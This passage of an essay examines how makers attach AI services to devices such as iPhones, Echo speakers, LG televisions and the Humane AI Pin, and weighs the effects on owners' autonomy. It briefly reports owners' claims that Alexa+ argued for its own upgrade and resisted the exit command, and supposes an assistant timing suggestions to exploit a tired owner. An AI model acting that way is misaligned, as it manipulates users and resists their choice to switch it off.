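The record probably also misses a lot, especially options that companies hide well. The ACCC learned about the Classic plan from customers' complaints and from forums such as Reddit, where people who had started to cancel described what they found. Someone who never opened the cancellation page had no reason to complain.

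Settlements are even harder to interpret. Amazon may have paid $2.5 billion because it expected to lose, or because it thought the bad publicity and lost management time of a long trial would be worse. The payment was large partly because Prime has many members, so its size is a poor guide to how badly Amazon treated any one of them.

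## What happens to owners who try to do without the service

Owners who avoid an attached AI service may have to buy another device. If they keep the one they have, turning off the assistant may also turn off functions they wanted to keep. They may have to find the right setting, and find it again after an update. They may still lose privacy if the version without the AI sends their words to the maker.

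### Turning off Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features on its devices, such as writing tools and message summaries. Until September 2026, an owner could turn them all off with one switch. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), the switch also deleted the AI models from the device. The models can take up to 14 GB (Quintet, *How to Turn Off Apple Intelligence*, 2026), about 11% of the storage on a 128 GB phone.

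Apple left the switch for turning off Apple Intelligence out of iOS 27, the iPhone software it released in September, and out of the matching Mac software. Fleishman (2026), in *Siri Classic brings old things back to life*, explains what owners can do instead. They can go back to the older assistant, Siri Classic, through Screen Time, a set of controls parents use to limit what children do on a device. The same menu can block writing assistance, image generation and ChatGPT. Owners have to turn off summaries, priority notifications, suggested email replies and voicemail suggestions elsewhere. Turning off all these features means changing about 11 settings in five menus, and even that doesn't disable Apple Intelligence altogether.

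The update also switched some Apple Intelligence features back on for people who had turned them off, the security researcher Will Dormann (2026) reported. According to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, however, the phone asks whether to enable Siri AI, and the owner can decline. Both can be right, because the question covers only the assistant, while Dormann's example was the writing tool. Dormann couldn't tell whether Siri Classic with the other settings left on involves less AI than Siri AI with them blocked, and most owners are unlikely to be able to tell either.

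Apple had changed the default once before, in early 2025. Tom's Guide reported that iOS 18.3 turned on Apple Intelligence automatically when people set up their phones, but that they could still turn it off with a single switch.

The blogger John Gruber compares asking for a switch to turn off Apple's AI to asking for one to turn off Spotlight, Apple's built-in search, implying that AI is now part of the system and not a separate product. Tsai (2026) replies in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* that owners can turn Spotlight off, and that this is a good thing. iPhones in the European Union and China also work without Siri AI, though some smaller features may be harder to separate.

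A small delay every day is worse than a one-time nuisance. Tsai quotes a June complaint by the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo that searching the web from Spotlight in the test version took several extra taps because Siri's results came first. Five extra seconds on each of 20 searches a day would add up to about ten hours a year. Turning Siri off completely may also disable other functions. One reader of Tsai's blog never uses Siri but keeps it on because CarPlay, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen, requires it.

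### The Echo setting that kept recordings at home

Some Echo owners could once talk to Alexa without sending Amazon a recording. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the speaker process the audio itself. Amazon withdrew the setting on March 28, 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, Amazon emailed the setting's users to explain that it was adding generative AI features that rely on its cloud.

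The setting worked on three models, and only in the US and in English. Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it. If Alexa had 100 million active users, as Bank of America's analysts assumed, that would be fewer than 30,000 people. But the percentage is weak evidence about demand, because most customers didn't have the setting and the rest had to find it first.

Amazon's explanation makes sense for Alexa+ but is less convincing for the original Alexa, which had worked with the setting until then. Amazon may not have wanted to maintain a separate system for so few people.

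Owners who did nothing ended up with a different setting, "Don't save recordings". The speaker now sends their audio to the cloud, and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reported that they also lost voice ID, which recognizes who is speaking. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company keeps a transcript for 30 days after the last request in a conversation unless the owner deletes it sooner. Deleting the transcript doesn't necessarily delete other records, such as the products the owner searched for.

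Every Echo still has a button that cuts the power to its microphones, but the speaker then can't respond to voice commands. The old setting let people use voice control while keeping their recordings at home, and they now have to choose between the two.

### Going back from Alexa+

In January 2026, Amazon began moving Prime members' Echo speakers to Alexa+ without asking first. A spokesperson called the new assistant "significantly more capable" and said Amazon wanted as many customers as possible to have it (*Amazon Alexa+ Is Now Available to Everyone*, 2026). The company said it had told customers about the change and how to reverse it, but *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) reports that many people on Reddit said they found out only when Alexa began to sound different. Both accounts are plausible, since people often overlook emails. According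 to Particle News, even customers who read the email couldn't refuse the change in advance.

To return to the original Alexa, a Prime member was supposed to say, "Alexa, exit Alexa+." Some owners said on Reddit that the command failed repeatedly, and a handful said the assistant defended the upgrade. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* advised people to keep asking or to type the request into the phone app.

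In March, a contributor to *Alexa Plus*, a discussion on a forum for blind and low-vision people, reported that Alexa+ came back after they disabled it through an Amazon account. Switching the speaker to another language removed the assistant, but switching back restored it. Many blind people depend on voice control, so an unwanted assistant may cause them more trouble than it causes someone who can easily use a screen.

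Another owner claimed they were "flooded with ads" after going back to the original Alexa, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026). Ads may vary between households and from week to week, so one report can't show that leaving Alexa+ increases them.

According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, owners can now leave the service by saying "End Alexa+" or using a website. The speaker then returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on, so after each request it listens for another without the word "Alexa" unless the owner turns the mode off separately. Owners can ignore the limited free version of Alexa+ in the phone app and on the website, but they can't deactivate it.

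Owners of Google's speakers may have less choice. Particle News reports that they can't return to the older assistant after moving to Gemini, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a brief summary of other outlets' reporting.

Owners who keep an old speaker can still lose some of its functions. In October 2026, Amazon removed the voice commands for the AUX input, a socket for connecting a record player or other source by cable, from four older Echo models. The socket still works, and owners can control it through the app (Keverenge, 2026, *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*). The loss is small unless the owner has trouble using an app.

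### A Copilot icon on LG televisions

In December 2025, a software update put an icon for Microsoft's Copilot on the home screens of some LG televisions. *LG TVs' unremovable Copilot shortcut* (Harding, 2025) describes an owner's complaint on Reddit that the icon was impossible to delete. The post drew more than 3,000 comments, according to Tom's Guide's *LG smart TVs just got an AI 'upgrade' that's impossible to remove*. TechBriefly (2025) reported that owners could hide the icon but not remove it.

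LG said the icon was only a shortcut to Copilot's website and that the microphone stayed off unless the owner gave permission. The company promised to let owners delete the icon but gave no date, according to Tom's Hardware's *LG responds swiftly to user backlash*.

Owners paid no fee for the icon, their televisions worked as before, and hiding it took little effort. But they objected that LG had changed televisions they already owned and given them no way to undo the change. Samsung also built Copilot into its 2025 televisions, but it lists the supported models on its website, so buyers could find out before paying. LG's quick promise fits the idea that reputation restrains a company that still has televisions to sell.

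### When the servers close

Sometimes owners lose the service because the company ends it. Humane sold the AI Pin, a $700 clip-on device with a camera, a microphone and a small projector, which required a $24 monthly subscription. On February 18, 2025, Humane announced that it was selling most of the company to HP for $116 million and that the pins would stop connecting to its servers in ten days. According to Stuff (2025), Humane explained that its "business priorities have shifted". Nolan (2025), in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*, reported that HP was acquiring Humane's AI technology and staff, but not to continue the pin.

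Android Authority reported that Humane's AI Pins could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions after February 28. Humane said that offline features such as "battery level" would still work, according to PetaPixel's *Humane’s AI Pin is Dead and All Devices Will Stop Working* (2025). Owners had to download their photos, videos and notes before Humane deleted them.

Humane offered refunds only for pins shipped on or after November 15, 2024, according to TechSpot. An owner who had bought one earlier and subscribed for ten months would have spent about $940 on a device that could now do little more than show its battery level.

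A firm that is closing and expects no more fees no longer has an incentive to keep subscribers' devices working. Neato's customers did better when their vacuums lost cloud services, but a regulator supported them and Neato's surviving parent company could supply replacements.

### How software pushes AI features

An assistant that resists being switched off is an extreme case of pressure that also appears in ordinary apps. For *Imposing AI*, three researchers in France collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 products over four months, starting in September 2024. They recorded features they came across themselves and asked for more examples from friends, relatives, colleagues and people on the social network Mastodon. They included only features that companies presented as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

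They then grouped the examples by design strategy and compared them with an existing catalogue of deceptive designs. In one group, companies promote AI at the expense of older features:

- AI takes up a lot of space. In Notion, a note-taking program, AI features fill nearly a third of a toolbar.
- AI gets special treatment. Snapchat keeps its AI chat above conversations with friends, even if the user never opens it.
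- AI gets in the way of other tasks. Pressing the space bar in Notion can open the assistant by accident.
- AI is on by default, and refusing it may be only temporary. Some apps offer "maybe later" but not "no".

The other group concerns how companies present AI. Sparkle icons make it look like magic, and names such as Copilot and Companion make it sound like a colleague. The search engine Qwant offered a "flash" AI answer that appeared long after the ordinary results.

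The researchers acknowledge that the usual definition of a deceptive design doesn't quite fit, because people know they're using AI and suffer no immediate loss such as an unintended purchase. They object to companies using their power over the interface to make people adopt something they didn't ask for. Their main concern is the environmental damage from greater AI use, not the rights of individual owners.

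The researchers can identify patterns with this method but can't measure how common they are. People are more likely to send in a feature that annoys them than one they hardly notice, and the researchers give no percentages because their sample isn't representative. They sorted the examples together, so the study doesn't show whether other people would classify them the same way. They didn't systematically compare AI features with other newly launched features, which companies also advertise with banners and bright buttons. They also didn't study why companies chose these designs or how users reacted.

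The examples also come mostly from apps and websites. One exception is Samsung's Galaxy S25, where a long press of the power button opens Gemini. Pressure from a phone's maker is harder to escape than pressure from an app, because someone who dislikes an app can often delete it and keep the phone.

### How many owners want to refuse

Complaints can show that something happened, but not how often. Some of the 3,000 comments about LG may have come from people who own other televisions, and owners who like a new feature, or never notice it, have little reason to post. Amazon's figure of 0.03%, by contrast, understates demand for privacy, because it leaves out everyone who wanted more of it but didn't have the setting or didn't know about it.

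The number of people who switch off an AI feature is also a poor measure of how many don't want it. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 phone owners don't want the AI, 150 of them look for a way to turn it off, and 90 succeed. Then 9% of owners have disabled it, and another 21% still have it but don't want it.

The wording of a survey could easily hide this. "Have you turned off the AI on your phone?" would count the 9% but miss the 21%. Many owners who like the AI and would never turn it off would still answer yes to "Should people be able to turn off AI?" "Do you use AI on your phone?" could undercount users, because someone who reads an automatic summary of a message may not think of it as AI. A good survey would name the features, ask whether the owner had wanted to disable any of them, and ask what happened. It would also need a representative sample of owners, since volunteers from a technology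 forum are more likely to know where the settings are.

The companies could answer some of these questions from their own records. Amazon, for example, could count how many Prime members asked to leave Alexa+, how many had to ask more than once, and how many later chose to return.

### Workarounds

Owners can sometimes refuse a service without any special skill. In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, which takes snapshots of a computer's screen so that the owner can search them later, and planned to switch it on by default. After security researchers criticized Recall, Microsoft made it optional. When it came out in 2025, owners could decline it and use the rest of the computer as usual.

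Owners of older phones may not have to do anything. Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so someone with the standard iPhone 15 can install iOS 27 and keep the older Siri. Other ways of avoiding the AI cost more:

| What the owner does | Money | Lost function | Effort and skill | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off AI features on an iPhone | None | Siri AI, summaries, writing and image tools | About 11 settings | No added cost |
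| Returns an Echo to the original Alexa | None | Alexa+ on the speaker | One command, if it works | Recordings still go to Amazon |
| Turns off an Echo's microphones | None | Voice control | One button | No audio goes to Amazon |
| Stays on older software | None at first | New features, and eventually some apps | Little at first | Security fixes eventually stop |
| Uses Home Assistant Voice instead of an Echo | $59 plus a computer | Depends on the setup | High | Speech can stay at home |

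Another free workaround is to set Siri to a language that Siri AI doesn't support. Fleishman notes that this disables Siri AI, though it may cause other inconveniences. It works only until Apple adds that language.

Mac owners with some technical confidence can use RemoveMacAI, a tool that Tsai describes. It installs a configuration profile, a settings file of the kind employers use to manage many computers at once. The tool turns off the AI features, deletes the models and stops the Mac from downloading them again. The owner can reverse all of this. The tool relies partly on restrictions that Apple built into macOS, which suggests that Apple could offer a simpler switch. Owners who use the tool have to trust another developer's software, and a future update could stop it from working.

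Replacing a smart speaker with Home Assistant gives the owner the most control but takes the most skill. *Forget Alexa*, published by Tom's Guide in September 2026, reports that UGREEN is launching an assistant that runs locally. A ready-made product like this may take less skill, but the owner would still depend on its maker for updates. People who only want to play music can buy a Bluetooth speaker with no assistant.

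Staying on older software is the easiest workaround at first, but how long it works depends on what the owner uses the device for. One commenter on Tsai's blog estimates that app developers can go about 18 months without updating a Mac before Apple's requirements effectively lock them out of their jobs. Gruber reports that some institutions with rules against AI won't allow macOS 27 until they can remove Apple Intelligence. These institutions can't buy new Macs that run only that version, so Apple loses those sales too.

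## When an attached service reduces autonomy

An iPhone owner who changes 11 settings to avoid Apple's AI has lost some time. Whether the owner has also lost some autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. The case against attached services usually rests on an argument like this:

1. People run their own affairs only if they have acceptable options and choose among them for their own reasons.
2. A firm that attaches an AI service to a device either takes away an acceptable option or steers people past their own reasons.
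3. The firm therefore reduces their autonomy.

Losing an acceptable option matters only if too few are left, and the argument doesn't show that too few are. For example, a shopper who can choose among twenty speakers and loses one still has nineteen. The second premise is also false of many services, such as an AI app that the owner can delete. Finally, the argument doesn't cover owners who have good options today only because the maker hasn't yet used its power to change the device.

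"Autonomy" can describe a whole life or one part of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. A smart speaker is very unlikely to determine whether anyone leads an autonomous life. The argument that an attached service reduces autonomy is more plausible as a claim about how far owners control the devices in their homes.

### Whether enough options are left

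*The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. To show why options matter, Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody put him there and his mind works well, but he has only trivial choices, so he can't run his own life.

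Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, quotes Raz on when people have enough options to be autonomous. They need options that let them use, throughout their lives, all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving around, imagining things and feeling affection. They must also be free to leave any of these capacities undeveloped. By this standard, a speaker maker could hardly reduce anyone's autonomy, because people who can't find a speaker without AI can still use all of these capacities.

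Wall thinks the standard is too easy to meet, because an Old Order Amish community would meet it without supporting autonomy. The standard also overlooks differences between people. Wall calls an option *vital* if a particular person needs it to go on living the life they have chosen. His example is a man who has built his life around a family farm and loses the farm to market pressure. Other jobs exist, but none lets him carry on as a farmer.

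A blind person who has used the original Alexa to run their home for years could be in a similar position, on a much smaller scale, if the assistant changed. For most other owners, the change would be a matter of taste. The number of speakers on sale therefore can't show whether every owner has enough options.

An attached service reduces autonomy when it replaces something, because owners who preferred the old version no longer have it. If owners can easily ignore the service, the company can fairly say that it has only added something. A speaker with timers and an optional AI service, for example, gives its owner more choice than a speaker with timers alone. Wall points out that more options aren't always better, because some are so enticing that they draw people away from their own plans, but few people find an AI subscription that hard to resist.

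Users can lose something of value when the old version goes, though the company might argue that it was worse. Wanting a quieter assistant, or one that keeps recordings at home, is a good aim. It therefore meets even Raz's condition that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, a condition that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds too strong.

People who like the new service also have an interest in being able to refuse it. Wall imagines someone who weighs several options, picks one, and then learns that it was the only one available. The person got what they wanted but feels that the choice lacked something. An owner who is happy with Alexa+ might feel the same after discovering that the command for leaving it doesn't work.

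### Cheaper devices and forced unbundling

An attached service can lower a device's price, which gives more options to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. Owners who decline the service may gain the most, like the guests in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example who avoided the extras. But in that model, customers who overlooked a charge fund the discount. They pay for something they didn't decide to buy, and the careful buyer's saving does nothing to restore their control. If subscribers know about the fee and think it worth paying, this problem disappears and the defense of cheap bundles is sound.

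A rule forcing makers to sell the device and the service separately, as some critics want, could override the preferences of buyers who like the bundle. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against coercing people in the name of what they "really" want, and a regulator who banned a popular bundle to protect its buyers' autonomy would come close to doing that.

A rule could instead let makers sell the bundle as long as they also offer the device alone. Buyers who like the bundle could still get it, though they might pay more if a second version were expensive to make and stock. Wall distinguishes an *interest* in an option from a *claim* to it. The farmer has an interest in keeping his way of life, but he has a claim to it only if that interest is important enough to justify the burden on everyone else. Owners who dislike AI clearly have an interest in a device without it. Their claim to a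 working off switch is fairly strong, because a switch is usually cheap to provide, but their claim to a separate line of speakers is much weaker.

The objection about overriding buyers' choices therefore applies to a ban on bundles, but not to a duty to let people refuse the service. A firm can also reduce some owners' autonomy without wronging them, if preserving their option would place too great a burden on other people.

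### Hidden influence

People can have many options and still not choose for their own reasons. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It distinguishes this from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay, and she coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who refuses. In both cases the staff know what she is doing. If she makes the threat but has no power to fire anyone, she manipulates them, because they misunderstand the choice they face.

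A person can manipulate someone without lying or meaning any harm. Suppose a man loves martinis but thinks he shouldn't drink. Some friends openly tempt him with martinis, and he gives in. Other friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated him, even though they helped him do what he thought best. He could take the first group's pressure into account when deciding, but he didn't know what the second group was doing.

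Device makers can fairly object that every product has some default. Susser and colleagues call an influence manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can work out why it is there, even if they know nothing about the psychology behind it. Phone buyers likewise expect a maker to preset its own assistant.

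A default becomes manipulative when the firm deliberately exploits an assumption that people reasonably make. Someone who reads an email about their subscription choices will assume it mentions the cheaper plan. If the Australian regulator is right that Microsoft deliberately left its cheaper plan, the one without Copilot, out of such an email, the omission is close to a textbook case of this manipulation. Microsoft denies misleading anyone.

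Automatic renewal is harder to classify. A firm that explains the renewal at sign-up hasn't hidden it, and the newspaper experiment found that most inert subscribers knew they would be slow to cancel. But seven months later, a subscriber may have forgotten about the renewal. A regular reminder would keep subscribers aware of it. A firm that stopped sending reminders because they led people to cancel would be relying on customers not to notice the renewal, which fits the definition of manipulation much better.

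Susser and colleagues also examine how the taxi app Uber kept its drivers working. It lined up the next ride before the current one ended, and when drivers tried to log off, it told them how close they were to an earnings target. Susser and colleagues judge that neither practice was clearly manipulative, because drivers could see what was happening. But they consider Uber's maps of passenger demand manipulative, because the maps mixed actual demand with predictions and misled drivers about where they would earn more. They add that reminders about earnings would also become worrying if Uber secretly timed them to when a driver's bills were due.

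An AI assistant that knows a household's purchases and habits could also time its suggestions for moments when the owner is likely to say yes. Asking whether the owner wants to reorder coffee is open influence, but choosing to ask when the owner's messages suggest that they are tired would be hidden influence aimed at one person's weakness. The records that Amazon says Alexa+ can use would help a firm do something like this, but access to those records doesn't show that Amazon does it.

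Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. Anne Barnhill gives the example of a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues answer that open pressure is coercion if the person can't resist it, and that otherwise the person has just acted on a bad reason. The disagreement matters for attached services because much of their pressure is visible, including banners, repeated prompts and, according to a few owners, an assistant that argued for its own upgrade. Dividing cases into coercion and bad reasons is a little too simple for these services. Someone who accepts an AI feature the fortieth time a phone offers it, just to stop the prompts, has hardly been forced, but hasn't been given a reason to want the feature either. Repeated prompts can weaken people's control over their devices even if "manipulation" is the wrong word.

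### The power to change the terms

Device owners who have good options and face no hidden pressure may still depend on the maker's goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, arguing that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of enslaved people whose master hardly ever interferes with them. They still aren't free, because he could interfere at any time.

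Domination comes in degrees, though nothing a speaker manufacturer does is comparable to slavery. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769, when the American colonies were lightly governed, that if England could make the colonists pay one penny in tax, it could make them pay their last. An owner whose assistant is free this year could say much the same about a firm that can introduce any fee it likes.

*Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) sets out Pettit's view that one party has power over another if it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interfering here means making someone's choices worse more or less on purpose. A firm that controls a speaker's software can interfere by removing a function or charging for it. It can't always do so with impunity, because customers may complain and regulators may step in.

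A company's power to change a device it has sold can be harmless. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob then controls her access to the alcohol, but on her instructions. Automatic security updates are similar if the owner agreed to them and can turn them off. The iPhone update that reportedly switched AI features back on was different because Apple acted on its own judgment of what owners would want rather than on their instructions.

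Some philosophers say that effective rules known to everyone are enough to stop power from being arbitrary, while others say that the people affected must have some control. Google's promise to keep existing speaker features free would meet the first standard if owners could enforce it, but it would meet the second only if they also had some say in the rules.

Defenders of non-domination hold that a firm's power to make a device worse matters even if the firm is so unlikely to use it that owners seem secure. They distinguish between making a master kinder and reducing his power. Concern for its reputation may make a device maker kinder to owners, while an enforceable right to keep a function takes away some of its power. This matters in practice because reputation protects owners least when a firm is about to leave the market.

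### What rivals can do about it

Taylor gives the best defense of the view that competition solves the problem. He quotes Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers doesn't depend completely on any one of them. Taylor argues that, similarly, workers whose boss can fire them without giving a reason aren't dominated if they can easily afford to leave for another job. In Butte, Montana, by contrast, workers were at the mercy of the Anaconda copper company when it dominated the local job market, because they had few other employers to turn to.

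The same reasoning applies to people choosing an AI app for their phone, who can download another in a minute if one gets worse. It also applies to a shopper who hasn't yet bought a speaker. It applies less to someone who already owns one, because Taylor's argument depends on affordable exit and switching speakers is costly.

Changing brands may not help either if every maker reserves the same powers, such as the power to remove a speaker's functions at will. Competition would help more if makers competed over the terms they offer, for example by promising to keep functions free for a certain number of years. But few buyers would choose a device because of such a promise unless they knew that other makers hadn't made one.

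### Whether buyers agreed to it

Firms can also point out that buyers accepted the terms, including those that allow later changes. In *What We Buy When We Buy Now*, Perzanowski and Hoofnagle tested how well people understand such terms. In 2016 they showed 1,299 American internet users a product page from an invented online shop. Of the 970 who saw a digital book, album or film with a link to terms restricting its use, only 14 opened the link.

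Among 333 people who saw a digital product with a "Buy Now" button, 83% thought they would own it and 86% thought they could keep it for as long as they wanted. More than 40% believed they could lend it or give it away, though almost every digital shop's terms forbid this. Sellers can also take digital products back, as Amazon did in 2009 when it deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and other books from customers' Kindles after disputes with publishers.

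Manne and Turkewitz (2017), in *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, object that Perzanowski and Hoofnagle never ask what it means to own something. The objection is reasonable for the 83% figure, which Perzanowski and Hoofnagle themselves treat only as a measure of people's overall impression. It is weaker for the 86% figure, because keeping a book has a quite definite meaning.

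The survey covered books, music and films, so it doesn't show what people believe about the functions of a speaker. Participants also weren't spending real money, which gave them less reason to read the terms. But the results suggest that a firm can easily make the limits clearer to buyers. Some participants saw a short notice on the product page that listed what buyers could and couldn't do. When asked what it meant, 141 of 327 mentioned a rule or limit, compared with 14 of the 310 who saw a "License Now" button and one of the 333 who saw "Buy Now" on a digital product.

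Better notices wouldn't fully fix the argument from consent. Wall distinguishes between choosing a way of life freely and continuing to direct it. A person can freely enter an arrangement that then gives someone else control, and having consented doesn't restore that control. Wall also notes that autonomous people regularly make binding commitments, such as marriage. A year's subscription at a fixed price is a much smaller commitment, and a buyer can weigh it. But a buyer who agrees that a firm may change anything at any time has nothing definite to weigh. So although consent is a good defense of specific terms that buyers understood, it does little to justify an unlimited right to change them.

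### Four cases

The table applies the three standards to four cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Are enough options left? | Is the influence open? | Are owners protected from changes at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's paid limits on Siri AI | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Alexa+ inside Prime | Yes, for most owners | Probably | Only weakly |
| The withdrawn Echo setting | Yes, for most owners | Yes | No |
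| Humane's closure | Yes, on other devices | Apparently | No |

A fee for extra use of an assistant is easy to justify if the firm discloses it, since owners keep the phone, some free use and the ability to run other assistants. Apple's version is slightly worse because the company hasn't said how much use is free. Apple can also change the limits at any time, but an owner who objects can use a rival's app. A published allowance, guaranteed for the normal life of the phone, would meet all three standards.

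When Amazon moved Prime members' speakers to Alexa+, most owners still had acceptable options because they could return to the original Alexa. Amazon probably also influenced them openly, since it says it told customers, and many who missed the message noticed the new voice. The $19.99 price for Alexa+ alone is more doubtful. Shoppers normally assume that a firm hopes to sell a product at its advertised price. If Amazon set this price mainly to make Prime look cheap, it exploited that assumption, but its reasons aren't public. The automatic switch also showed that Amazon can replace the assistant in a customer's home whenever it chooses, and customers can switch back only while Amazon keeps the original Alexa running.

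Amazon withdrew an Echo setting that let people keep their recordings at home, and those who had already bought the speakers could do nothing to keep it. Amazon warned the people who used the setting, so it didn't manipulate them, and most other owners would hardly have noticed. Less than 0.03% of customers used the setting, which affects how much harm the change did but not whether Amazon had the power to remove functions from its customers' speakers, including those of customers who never used the setting. The small number also helps Amazon argue that it had no duty to maintain the setting, but that argument concerns the owners' claim rather than their autonomy.

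Owners of Humane's AI Pin had bought a device that its maker could disable by closing its servers. When Humane did so, they still had other options, since an ordinary phone could do nearly everything the pin had done. There is no sign that Humane covertly steered them.

It is less clear that Humane interfered with its customers in Pettit's sense, since it didn't set out to make their choices worse. A firm that runs out of money may have no choice about closing its servers, but Humane said only that its priorities had changed, which sounds more like a decision. Wall argues that the difference between interference by other people and obstruction by circumstances matters less to the value of someone's options than philosophers usually claim. Here the difference matters mainly when deciding whom to blame, since owners had a useless pin either way.

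Almost any device with automatic updates leaves its owner somewhat exposed to changes the maker can make at will, so protection from such changes is a very demanding standard. It is more useful for comparing devices than for dividing them into good and bad. For example, the maker of a television that works without the internet can take little away from its owner, while someone whose wristband can't do anything without a server depends almost entirely on the firm that runs the server.

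### Higher prices, annoyance and lost privacy

Many complaints about attached services are reasonable but have little to do with autonomy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) separates the economic harm of manipulation from what it describes as the deeper harm to autonomy. The two don't always occur together. Someone who refuses to pay for Alexa+ because they think the price is outrageous has exercised their autonomy. A high price starts to reduce autonomy when it leaves a person without an acceptable alternative. How high that price is depends on the household, because some can't afford an extra $100 for a speaker without AI, while others would find it only a nuisance.

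How much an annoying feature reduces autonomy depends on how hard it is to refuse. An unwanted icon that owners can hide, like Copilot on LG's televisions, takes little control away from them. If refusing a feature takes so many steps that people give up, they have lost some control. The same steps may irritate an engineer but be an obstacle for someone who finds menus confusing.

People can also give up privacy without giving up autonomy. An owner who knows that Amazon receives recordings and accepts this in return for voice control has made a choice. The owner's autonomy is at risk if a firm uses the recordings to exploit moments of weakness, or if it removes the private option once the owner relies on voice control.

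A service can reduce someone's autonomy even when it leaves them better off in every other way. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. An assistant that secretly arranged a household's evenings could make them more enjoyable, and the household would still have reason to object. But people can decide to take advice, and someone who asks an assistant for a film and accepts its first suggestion has given up very little autonomy.

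Most of these decisions are small, so the loss of autonomy matters less. Susser and colleagues observe that Americans generally think consumer decisions need less protection from outside influence than political ones. By that standard, a preset assistant on a television matters little unless people also rely on it for election news.

### Whether the revenue motive matters

A firm's desire for recurring revenue has little bearing on whether its service reduces autonomy. If an update removes the only function that lets a blind owner run their home independently, the owner loses just as much whether the firm wanted subscriptions or a program that was simpler to maintain. The firm's power over owners doesn't depend on its motives either. A charity that could rewrite its speakers' software at will would have as much control over their owners as a for-profit company that could do the same.

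Intentions matter more for manipulation, because Susser and colleagues count a hidden influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it. An accidentally confusing menu doesn't qualify. But a firm can want revenue without hiding anything, as most shops do. It can also hide its influence for reasons other than revenue, just as friends might hide theirs to keep a man away from martinis.

A firm's motive still helps predict how it will use its power. Regulators who know that a firm depends on subscriptions, for example, can look first at how hard they are to cancel. But regulators can't infer from recurring revenue alone that owners have lost autonomy. Nabu Casa also earns recurring revenue, and its customers can still control their lights by voice after they stop paying.
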